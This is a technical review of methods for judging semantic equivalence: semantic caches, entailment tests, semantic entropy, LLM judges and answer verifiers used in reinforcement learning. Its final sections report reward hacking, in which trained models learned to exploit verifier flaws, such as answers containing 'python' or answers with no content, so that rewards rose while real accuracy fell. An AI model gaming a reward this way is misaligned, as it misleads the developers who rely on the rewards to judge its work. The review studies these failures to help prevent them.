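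Deng and colleagues left out dates because comparing them is more complex, but there are individual examples. In one from *InstCache* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, matched a request for the latest news of February 2024 with one for "current news in the world as of 2024". In another, which involves a dropped constraint instead of a date, it matched a request for a calculator in Python and then JavaScript with one for a calculator in Python.

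Small changes are probably harder to detect in longer texts, because each word is a smaller part of the whole. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), negation and other alterations had less effect in full-length web texts than in short sentences.

Anyone building a larger set of near misses has to check that the edits change the meaning. *Sentence Smith* (2025) describes a program that edits sentences and keeps a pair only if an entailment model classifies it as a contradiction with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators then checked a sample of 200 pairs. The entailment filter also removes pairs that entailment models have trouble classifying, so the remaining pairs would favour an entailment model in a comparison with embeddings.

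### Moving the threshold

Gill and colleagues tested different similarity thresholds on a validation set with equal numbers of duplicate and non-duplicate question pairs. With MPNet, a small encoder, a threshold of 0.3 gave a precision of 54%, meaning that 54% of the accepted matches were right, compared with 50% if every pair were accepted. The best threshold was 0.83, which gave a precision of 92% and an F1 score of 0.89. This implies that the cache found about 86% of the duplicates. For Albert, another small encoder, the best threshold was 0.78, so a threshold that works well for one model may not suit another.

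At the top of the scale, each further step costs more than it saves. Schroeder and colleagues ran a cache with fixed thresholds on 60,000 chatbot prompts, most of them paraphrases written by a language model. The last column follows from the other two:

| Threshold | Queries answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all queries | Wrong answers, as a share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|
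| 0.97 | 67% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the false matches, but it also cut correct reuse from about 62% of queries to about 35%. False matches fell mostly because there were fewer matches overall, so a cached answer was hardly more reliable at 0.99 than at 0.97.

Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in real conversations with ChatGPT. They ran GPTCache on English prompts from a public collection and had DeepSeek V3, a language model, judge whether each matched pair would have similar answers. At a threshold of 0.9, GPTCache returned hits for 22.00% of prompts, and DeepSeek V3 rejected 29.86% of those hits. At 0.95, hits fell to 17.68% of prompts, but the share rejected rose to 33.55%, because the stricter threshold removed more good matches than bad ones. Some of the rejections are debatable,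 such as that of a question about writing a blog post matched with a request for help setting up a blog. Others are clearly correct, such as that of "what if jon snow was batman?" matched with "what if batman met a snow man?"

An earlier comparison shows that a default similarity threshold can produce many false hits. Gill and colleagues filled a cache with 1,000 questions and then sent 1,000 more, of which 300 reworded a stored question and 700 were unique. GPTCache wrongly returned a stored answer to 233 of the 700 unique questions. MeanCache did so for only 89, but it missed more of the reworded questions, matching 78% of them against GPTCache's 85%. The comparison favours MeanCache, which used a tuned threshold and a stronger encoder, while GPTCache used its suggested threshold of 0.7. When MeanCache used Albert, as GPTCache did, its reported precision and recall imply about 120 false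 hits, so the encoder explains less than half of the gap.

### Why no single threshold works

If right and wrong matches had clearly different similarity scores, a single threshold could separate them. Schroeder and colleagues tested this on 45,000 classification prompts. The average similarity was 0.84 for one group and 0.85 for the other, and the two distributions overlapped almost completely. They also estimated the best threshold for each stored prompt. These ranged from 0.71 to 1.0, so a value that suits one prompt can be far too loose or too strict for another.

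Two features of this test make the overlap look worse than it would be elsewhere. First, the prompts ask for one-word labels, and a match counts as correct if the two labels agree. Descriptions of two quite different books can be a correct match, because the answer to both is "Books". Second, vCache compares a stored answer with a fresh one only when its confidence estimate is too low to reuse the stored answer, so the distributions leave out the clearest hits.

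Similarity was a better guide to correct matches on the chatbot prompts, where matches are paraphrases. The share of correct matches rose from low values at low similarity to nearly 100% at the highest similarity. Even so, using one threshold for all prompts worked poorly. When Schroeder and colleagues learned a single threshold with a 2% limit on wrong answers, it settled close to 1.0, and the cache answered only 14% of queries. Learning a separate threshold for each stored prompt raised this to 41%, with fewer errors.

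Frias's balanced pairs give one reason for the variation. The best thresholds for variants close to the original wording and for distant variants differed by a median of 0.26, and the kind of pair cannot be determined from the cosine alone. He also applied five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from existing software and published advice, to all nine set-ups. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.70.

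### The information-loss argument

Perhaps a cleverer rule than a threshold could rescue the same embeddings. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, argue that there is a limit to this. They call a cache hit valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question. Let X stand for the texts involved (the stored question, the new question and the stored answer), Z for the embeddings of the two questions, and V for whether the hit is valid. The mutual information I(V; X) measures how much X reveals about V. Since a model computes Z from X, it follows that

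I(V; Z) = I(V; X) − I(V; X | Z).

The last term is the information about validity that the texts add once the embeddings are known. If it is greater than zero, no rule that uses only the embeddings can recover all the information about validity in the texts.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gave "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and "Who owns over 50% of the company?" exactly the same embedding. Any rule based only on embeddings would treat the two questions alike, even where their answers differ. Tuning the rule would not help, because the embeddings would not contain the difference.

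The mathematics is sound, but it does not show how large the last term is for any given model. An embedding of a thousand numbers can hold a lot of detail, and the loss could be serious in one model and negligible in another. A bad result with cosine similarity also does not prove that the embeddings have lost the information. Cosine similarity reduces two embeddings to a single number, which can discard distinctions that the embeddings still contain.

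The term can also be positive because X includes the stored answer and Z does not, however good the embeddings are. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, both questions ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and the stored answer is the Matterhorn. The hit is invalid because the correct answer is Mont Blanc, and comparing even perfect embeddings of the two questions would not expose the error. Zhang and colleagues' defence goes back to the stored text and embeds parts of it separately.

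### Partial remedies

One remedy is to train the embeddings for equivalence instead of relatedness. Over 50 rounds of training on duplicate and non-duplicate questions, Gill and colleagues raised MPNet's precision from 0.74 to 0.85 and Albert's from 0.74 to 0.81. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, so such gains may not carry over to other texts. Frias tried replacing the weak model in the program he audited with mxbai, one of the strongest in his balanced test, but it scored 0.433 on the separately written texts, which is below chance. He then added the share of words the two texts have in common as a second input, and the new rule scored 0.750 on the project's own texts but 0.533 on the separate ones.

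Another approach keeps several embeddings per text. MVR-cache, the system that Noshad and colleagues built, trains a small model to split each prompt at suitable punctuation marks and embeds every part. It then looks for the best partner of each part in the other prompt. In their worked example, the new prompt has two parts and the stored one has three:

| | Stored part 1 | Stored part 2 | Stored part 3 |
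|---|---|---|---|
| New part 1 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| New part 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Both new parts match stored part 2 well, with an average score of 0.815. In the other direction, the stored parts' best scores are 0.05, 0.83 and 0.02, which average only 0.30 because two of them have no counterpart in the new prompt. MVR-cache takes the mean of the two directions, about 0.56. Scoring both directions helps catch added constraints, since matching only from the new prompt to the stored one would miss an extra condition in the stored prompt.

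With thresholds set by vCache's method and wrong answers limited to 1%, splitting prompts into parts raised the share of queries answered from the cache on all four datasets. The largest gain, 37%, came on web searches under a protocol that stores every incoming prompt. Total running time fell by 6% on one dataset and by about 2% or less on the other three. Training needed 3,000 labelled prompts per dataset, though a splitter trained on one question-answering set also helped on another. The method probably helps less when two prompts differ by a single word, such as "withhold" and "administer". Those words would usually fall inside otherwise identical parts, whose embeddings would still be almost the same.

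A third remedy is to pass likely matches to a cross-encoder, a model that reads both texts together. An embedding model summarises each text separately, whereas a cross-encoder can compare "withhold" with "administer" directly. But a cross-encoder has to run once for every pair, so checking a query against a million stored questions would take a million runs. Developers therefore use an embedding search first to select the likely matches.

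Frias reports one test of this, with an entailment model as the second check. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the project's own texts and 0.533 on a separate set. That set had only 40 texts, so the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, and the check could be anything from harmful to modestly useful. GPT-4 did far better in the same role in the 2023 study of reworded test questions, but the non-matching pairs there were random, not near misses.

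## Can entailment models and language models decide whether two texts say the same thing?

Entailment models and language models can usually decide whether two short, well-formed texts say the same thing. In most of the studies below, they agree with human raters on between 80% and 98% of pairs. They do worse when two texts agree only in part. Both kinds of model read the two texts together, as a cross-encoder does.

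### The two-way entailment test

The test runs an entailment model on a pair of texts once in each direction. The model labels each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the texts match only if both labels are "entailment".

When the texts are answers to a question, the program also has to supply the question. "Paris" alone is not a statement, so nothing follows from it, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it makes the same claim as "It is Paris". *Semantic Uncertainty* puts the question in front of each answer before passing the two answers to DeBERTa, a fairly small network trained on labelled pairs of sentences. Answers that are already full sentences need this less. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ran an entailment model without the question, and it agreed with a human annotator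 about as often as GPT-4o-mini did, though GPT-4o-mini was given the question.

Some programs need a score instead of a yes or a no. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of entailment in the two directions and takes the square root. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is only 0.3, so a high probability in one direction cannot make up for a low one in the other.

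### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses the two-way test to measure how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced it in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another run might well produce a different one. The procedure is as follows:

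1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, in both directions. If both directions are entailments, add the answer to that cluster. If it fits no cluster, start a new one.
4. Repeat step 3 until every answer has a cluster.
5. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, and compute the entropy of the totals.

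For a question x and clusters c, the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x),

where p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. The program can then use each cluster's share of the sampled answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is

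−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If each string counted separately, every answer would have a share of 0.1 and the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. It would be just as high if the ten answers named ten different cities, so an entropy over strings cannot distinguish a model that varies its phrasing from one that is guessing.

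Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one. This rate, the AUROC, was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy computed from string probabilities. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. It can also be high when every answer is correct, since a prompt like "Name a continent" has seven correct answers.

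*Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges that the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the model classifies "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but does not classify those two as equivalent to each other. If "October 1998" comes first, the other two join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "1998" comes first and "October 1998" second, "October 1998" joins the cluster, but "1 October 1998" is compared only with "1998" and starts its own cluster, so the entropy is 0.64.

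Ten answers also tend to understate the entropy, because rare meanings may not turn up among them. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing small samples with samples of 100. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and one of their formulas estimates the number of meanings as

kn / (n − f₁),

where n is the number of answers, k the number of meanings seen and f₁ the number of meanings seen only once. In the Australian example this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3. McCabe and colleagues combined the formula with entailment scores, and the resulting count of meanings was better at flagging wrong answers than semantic entropy itself. Missed matches push the other way, because they split one meaning into several clusters and raise the entropy.

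The number of comparisons also becomes a problem with large collections. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) clusters factual claims from many model outputs and checks each claim only against those with the most similar embeddings. A later step breaks up the larger clusters.

### Reducing each answer to its core first

In canonicalisation by prompt, a program has a language model reduce each response to a short standard answer, then compares those answers instead of the full responses. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B-Instruct a question and a full-sentence response, had it extract the short answer, then lower-cased the result and removed spaces. This was enough for mathematics, because two numbers or symbols can be compared directly. For other questions, the extraction still produced variants such as "Seattle" and "Seattle,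 WA", so the same model judged which short answers were equivalent. This extra step again relies on pairwise judgements, which may not be transitive.

Nakkiran and colleagues used this method to test whether models are calibrated over meanings. They sampled 50 responses to each question and took the share of responses with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the questions where that share is 70%, the most common meaning is right 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict the next token, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did as well as large ones.

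Later training often broke this calibration, and many models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on people's preferences did not. Reasoning step by step before answering also disturbed calibration on mathematics. On school problems, base models that reasoned this way were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of their responses.

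Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the training objective. If a model put 70% of its probability on one meaning but was right only 60% of the time, it could lower its prediction error by making every phrasing of that meaning a little less likely. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell in advance how its answers will divide between meanings, which it usually can't if it has to work through a problem first. They proved that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements, but the rest of the argument is a conjecture with experimental support. The measurements also depend on the extraction step. If it failed to merge "Seattle" with "Seattle, WA", the measured confidence would fall even though the model hadn't changed.

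A single prompt can also group all the answers at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a language model return one cluster number per answer, which guarantees consistent clusters and replaces up to 90 entailment checks for ten answers. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" goes in the same cluster as "Paris is the capital city of France". That makes sense for grouping facts, but a program that monitors how certain a service sounds would need to keep them apart.

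When answers are short, an entailment model can work less well than exact matching. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares answers to trivia and search questions in two ways, by exact match after normalising the strings and by two-way entailment with a small model. Switching to entailment lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. These wrong merges are a plausible cause of the drop, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

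### How often the verdicts agree with people

*Semantic Uncertainty* reports that its entailment test agreed with hand labels on 92.7% of 300 trivia samples and about 95% of 300 reading-comprehension samples. Accuracy fell to 61% on 100 samples when the researchers made the answers so random that many became nonsensical.

McCabe and colleagues made a harder comparison. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions that each have several correct answers, and kept 131 after a person removed duplicates and unsuitable ones. They then collected 100 responses to each question from GPT-4o-mini and had one person sort the responses by meaning. For some questions, every response meant the same thing. The table gives the share of response pairs on which each method agreed with that person. For the embedding methods, the radius is the largest distance at which two embeddings count as neighbours.

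| Method | Responses with several meanings | Responses with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, both directions | 84% | 80% |
| Entailment model, both directions | 85% | 89% |
| Embedding clusters, radius 0.05 | 82% | 77% |
| Embedding clusters, radius 0.15 | 66% | 76% |

Every pair in the last column is a true match, so every disagreement there is a missed match. The entailment model missed 11% of matches and GPT-4o-mini missed 20%. Embeddings came close with a well-chosen radius but did much worse with a poor one.

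People also disagree about meaning, which limits what such scores can show. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, two annotators rated the quality of 100 clusters from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. They agreed on 87% of 360 decisions about whether a claim belonged in a cluster. A third annotator settled the disagreements, and a language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the final labels. This may be higher than the correlation between the two annotators because the researchers could see those labels when they developed the prompts.

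The answer also depends on how strictly a study defines agreement. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge and two experts scored lists of five responses by how the responses grouped in meaning. Across 100 lists, the judge matched the experts' agreed score exactly 66% of the time and came within one point of it 91% of the time.

Overall agreement with human scores can hide a difference between matches and non-matches. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies judges that decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. When prompts exposed labels to the judges, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 to 0.87 on non-matching pairs but only 0.23 to 0.41 on matching ones. Part of that gap is probably statistical, because the human scores for true matches averaged 9.8, close to the top of the scale, and correlations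 tend to be low when scores barely vary.

Most of the models used as judges in these studies are small or outdated. Newer models may well agree with people more often, but they cannot settle cases where people disagree with each other.

### Texts that agree only in part

Added detail is a common source of missed matches. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The split would have been right for someone who needed the exact day. Strict entailment cannot account for which details matter to the user unless the question makes that clear.

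Vague answers also cause trouble. "A city in Ontario" follows from both "Ottawa" and "Toronto" but entails neither, so the strict test puts it in its own cluster. A more lenient rule might accept any two answers that do not contradict each other. "A city in Ontario" would then match both "Ottawa" and "Toronto", which do not match each other, so the clusters would depend on which answer came first.

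Two long texts usually agree only in part. If two biographies share nine claims and differ on the tenth, they are not equivalent, but a bare "no" hides how much they agree. A model that reads them whole may also overlook the difference. Farquhar and colleagues split long texts into claims, using a program to extract 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. This identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. To compare two passages, a program could split both in a similar way and report which claims match, though any claim lost in the splitting would go unchecked.

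The verdict can also depend on the order of the two texts, though it should not, because equivalence holds in both directions. The two-way entailment test avoids this problem by design, since swapping the texts only changes which direction the program checks first. A language model judge given a single prompt, such as "Do these two answers mean the same?", may change its verdict after a swap, because language models can be sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists things. Asking in both orders and accepting only a double "yes" restores the symmetry, but it doubles the number of calls and misses every true match on which the two verdicts differ.

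### Requiring several tests to agree

False matches are especially harmful when researchers build sets of paraphrases to test whether a model answers consistently. If a paraphrase has changed the question, a model that answers both versions correctly will look inconsistent. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, therefore kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for exactly the same information as the original and an entailment model found entailment in both directions with a score of at least 0.75. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the paraphrases, so it might overlook its own mistakes. The entailment model has a better chance of catching them because it is a different kind of model.

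Annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. Agreement was higher when several judges had to approve each pair. In a follow-up, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (2026), annotators agreed with a similar procedure on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. These rates do not measure how many good paraphrases the tests rejected.

Suppose each test wrongly accepts 10% of bad paraphrases and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and that their errors are independent. Requiring two tests to agree cuts false matches to 1% of the bad paraphrases but raises missed matches to 19% of the good ones. With four tests, missed matches reach 34%. Real tests tend to fail on the same difficult pairs, so the drop in false matches and the rise in missed matches would both be smaller.

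Requiring several tests to agree is often a good tradeoff when building a test set, because a program can generate more candidates. It can still skew the set. The follow-up dropped every question with fewer than five valid wordings, and questions with many conditions are probably the hardest to reword in a way that passes every test. Semantic entropy differs because every sampled answer has to go into a cluster. Requiring several tests to agree there would split answers that mean the same thing, making the model look less certain than it is.

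## How are free-form answers checked against a reference answer?

Grading is simpler than grouping answers by meaning, because each answer only has to be compared with a reference answer. Developers use this check to score models on benchmarks and to train them. Recent language models grade about as well as people when the answers are short and each question has a single correct answer. Rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they regularly reject correct ones. Language models can make both mistakes, and the wrong answers they accept can ruin a training run.

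### One answer, four checks

Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 448/15625 and a model replies 0.028672. The two numbers are exactly equal, because 15625 × 0.028672 = 448.

Exact matching rejects the answer. Removing spaces or changing letter case would not help, because character-level rules like these cannot convert a fraction to a decimal.

A mathematical parser compares values instead. Math-Verify, an open-source program from the company Hugging Face, finds the final answer in a response, converts it and the reference into mathematical expressions, and tests whether they are equal. It should accept 0.028672 if it extracts both answers correctly. Users must choose whether it looks for plain expressions or LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the wrong choice can make it miss the answer.

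In answer matching, a language model reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. It can handle equivalent answers that are difficult to cover with rules, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes" (an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). To match a fraction to a decimal, though, the model has to do the division itself, and a small model might get it wrong.

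A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem or follow the reasoning in the response, so it may accept a wrong answer that is argued convincingly.

Matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking the answer directly. If a question asks for a network of points that contains a loop, a program can just look for a loop. Chandak and colleagues point out that it can be much harder to decide whether the network is the same as a reference network drawn differently.

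### Answer matching compared with multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but a model can find the right option without knowing the answer. Chandak and colleagues therefore propose replacing them with answer matching. To demonstrate the flaw, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing would score 10%.

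They then compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and Math-Verify's verdicts on its free-form answers served as the ground truth. For each method, they measured agreement with the ground truth by Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A is the share of answers on which two graders agree. E is the agreement expected by chance, which is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all their verdicts that are "correct". A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders each accept half the answers and agree on 90% of them, E is 0.5 and π is 0.8. If each accepts 90% of the answers and they still agree on 90%, E rises to 0.82 and π falls to 0.44.

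| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model assessing each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The reference answer therefore mattered far more than the size of the model. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were cases where the model got credit for a problem it got wrong in free form. Assessing each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved, so similar overall scores are weak evidence that two grading methods agree.

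About half the answers were correct, so a π of 0.97 means that the small Qwen3 model and Math-Verify agreed on roughly 98.5% of all the answers. But this comparison cannot show that the language model is better than the rules, because it counted a disagreement against Qwen3 even when Math-Verify had wrongly rejected an answer that Qwen3 accepted.

Human grading gives a more independent test. Chandak and colleagues evaluated 800 responses from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two graders compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators when needed. The results cover the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer.

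On these questions, the larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two human graders agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without the reference answer did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged this way, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The grading method also changed the ranking of models. On the selected GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% when models answered without options, and the best model scored 60%. Answer matching did not have to cost more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

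However, the selection removed more than half of the original questions, many of which only made sense alongside their answer options. The results do not cover questions with several correct answers, unless the references include them all. Chandak and colleagues also did not test what happens when a model gives vague or multiple answers that could increase its chance of matching the reference. This matters most when the verifier's verdicts are used for training, because training rewards any answer the verifier accepts.

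### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a problem several times and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

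A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose three of eight answers are correct. With a perfect verifier, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. If the verifier marks one of the correct answers wrong, that answer's advantage becomes −0.58, the same as for the wrong ones, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

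When every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens if the verifier rejects the only correct answer in a group. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, which strongly reinforces the mistake.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the average effect with a simple model. If a verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, the average reward is 1 − m for a correct answer and f for a wrong one. The difference between them,

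J = 1 − f − m,

is the strength of the learning signal. With no false matches and 14% missed matches, J is 0.86. If f and m add up to 1, the verdicts say nothing about correctness. The formula treats errors as random, which real errors often are not.

### How often rule-based verifiers reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based verifiers, including Math-Verify, on problems from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct. But on average the rules accepted only 86% of the correct answers from a strong reasoning model, and only 78% on the most difficult set. Missed matches were rarer for weaker models, which may help explain why Math-Verify and the language models agreed so well on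 Qwen2.5-7B's answers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined about 226,000 answers that another rule-based program, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The main causes of these wrong rejections were words in the answer or reference and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The wrongly rejected answers made up less than a tenth of all answers, since the model gave four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems.

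Missed matches were more common in training, where Xu and colleagues used difficult problems. On average, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected up to 20% of the answers. Early in training, it accepted no answers for half of the problems, while the language models accepted none for only 35%. The model being trained could have learned from the 15% of problems that make up the difference, but it got no signal from them.

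*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. It supports the general pattern for rule-based verifiers and adds that the number of matches they miss depends heavily on the subject and the verifier's configuration. On general science questions, rule-based verifiers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In an audit by E. Xin, four configurations of common mathematical verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers. Two configurations of one verifier disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

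Rules can also produce false matches. Xin found a verifier that accepted an answer that differed from the reference by 1 whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Anyone reporting a score from Math-Verify or a similar program should therefore state the program's version and settings.

### Why language models sometimes do much worse

Gupta and Joshi also report a direct comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH500, a standard selection of 500 problems from MATH:

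| Verifier | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Language model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

The percentages are shares of all 500 problems, so the language model was wrong on 249 of them, almost half. Both error rates would be higher if missed matches were measured as a share of the correct answers and false matches as a share of the wrong answers.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the near-perfect agreement that Chandak and colleagues found on similar problems. The most likely explanation is that Cai and colleagues' language model verifier had no reference answer, since they list only the problem and the model's solution as its input. Without a reference, even DeepSeek-V3 did much worse as a judge and mostly accepted wrong answers. Cai and colleagues' verifier also had only 1.5 billion parameters, which would make solving the problems harder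 still.

Other results in the review suggest that no single error rate applies to all language models. Specialised verifiers tend to be more accurate than general models, but some are more likely to reject correct answers than to accept wrong ones. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which kind of error a verifier tends to make depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a language model.

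A verifier's error rate also depends on the answers it checks. For a verifier without a reference answer, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger, probably because their mistakes were harder to spot. Researchers have measured most error rates on a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change during training, so a rate measured beforehand may not hold.

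### What verifier errors do to the trained model

According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning. When Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, its MATH500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's training, however, collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

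A false match that follows a pattern can be far worse, because the model can learn to produce the pattern. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier for arithmetic tasks that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the model did not exploit the flaw.

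Models also adapt when a verifier fails to recognise correct answers. One learned to answer in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English. Another learned to put its final answer in the LaTeX box that Math-Verify looks for. These adaptations are mostly harmless if the answers stay correct, but correct answers that the verifier always rejects still get no reward.

Huang and colleagues saw a language model verifier fail during training. They had fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise correct answers that rule-based checks had rejected. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the share of these answers it found from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when they used the verifier for training, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct eventually fell while the rewards kept rising. The model being trained had found patterns that the verifier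 accepted regardless of the answer, including some with no content.

The original model, without this fine-tuning, showed no sign of such exploitation in the same role. Neither did a verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Higher accuracy on a fixed test set was therefore a poor guide to which verifier would be safe to train against.

### Using rules first and a language model second

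Matching rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so many developers keep those verdicts and ask a language model only about the rejections. The model can recover matches the rules missed without having to run on every answer. However, it can't catch answers that the rules wrongly accepted, and it may wrongly accept others itself.

Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a fixed set of answers, the combination found about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and its precision stayed above 98%. Training with it took 25.7% longer and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

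Xu and colleagues instead trained a model, TinyV, on 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong ones. When Prime Verifier rejects a response, TinyV reads it along with the problem and the reference answer. TinyV added only 6% to the cost of training. Cai and colleagues later used TinyV for the same purpose, with less success. The table gives average benchmark scores after training, which are comparable only within a row because the studies used different benchmarks.

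| Study and trained model | Rules only | Rules, then a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 |
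| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 |

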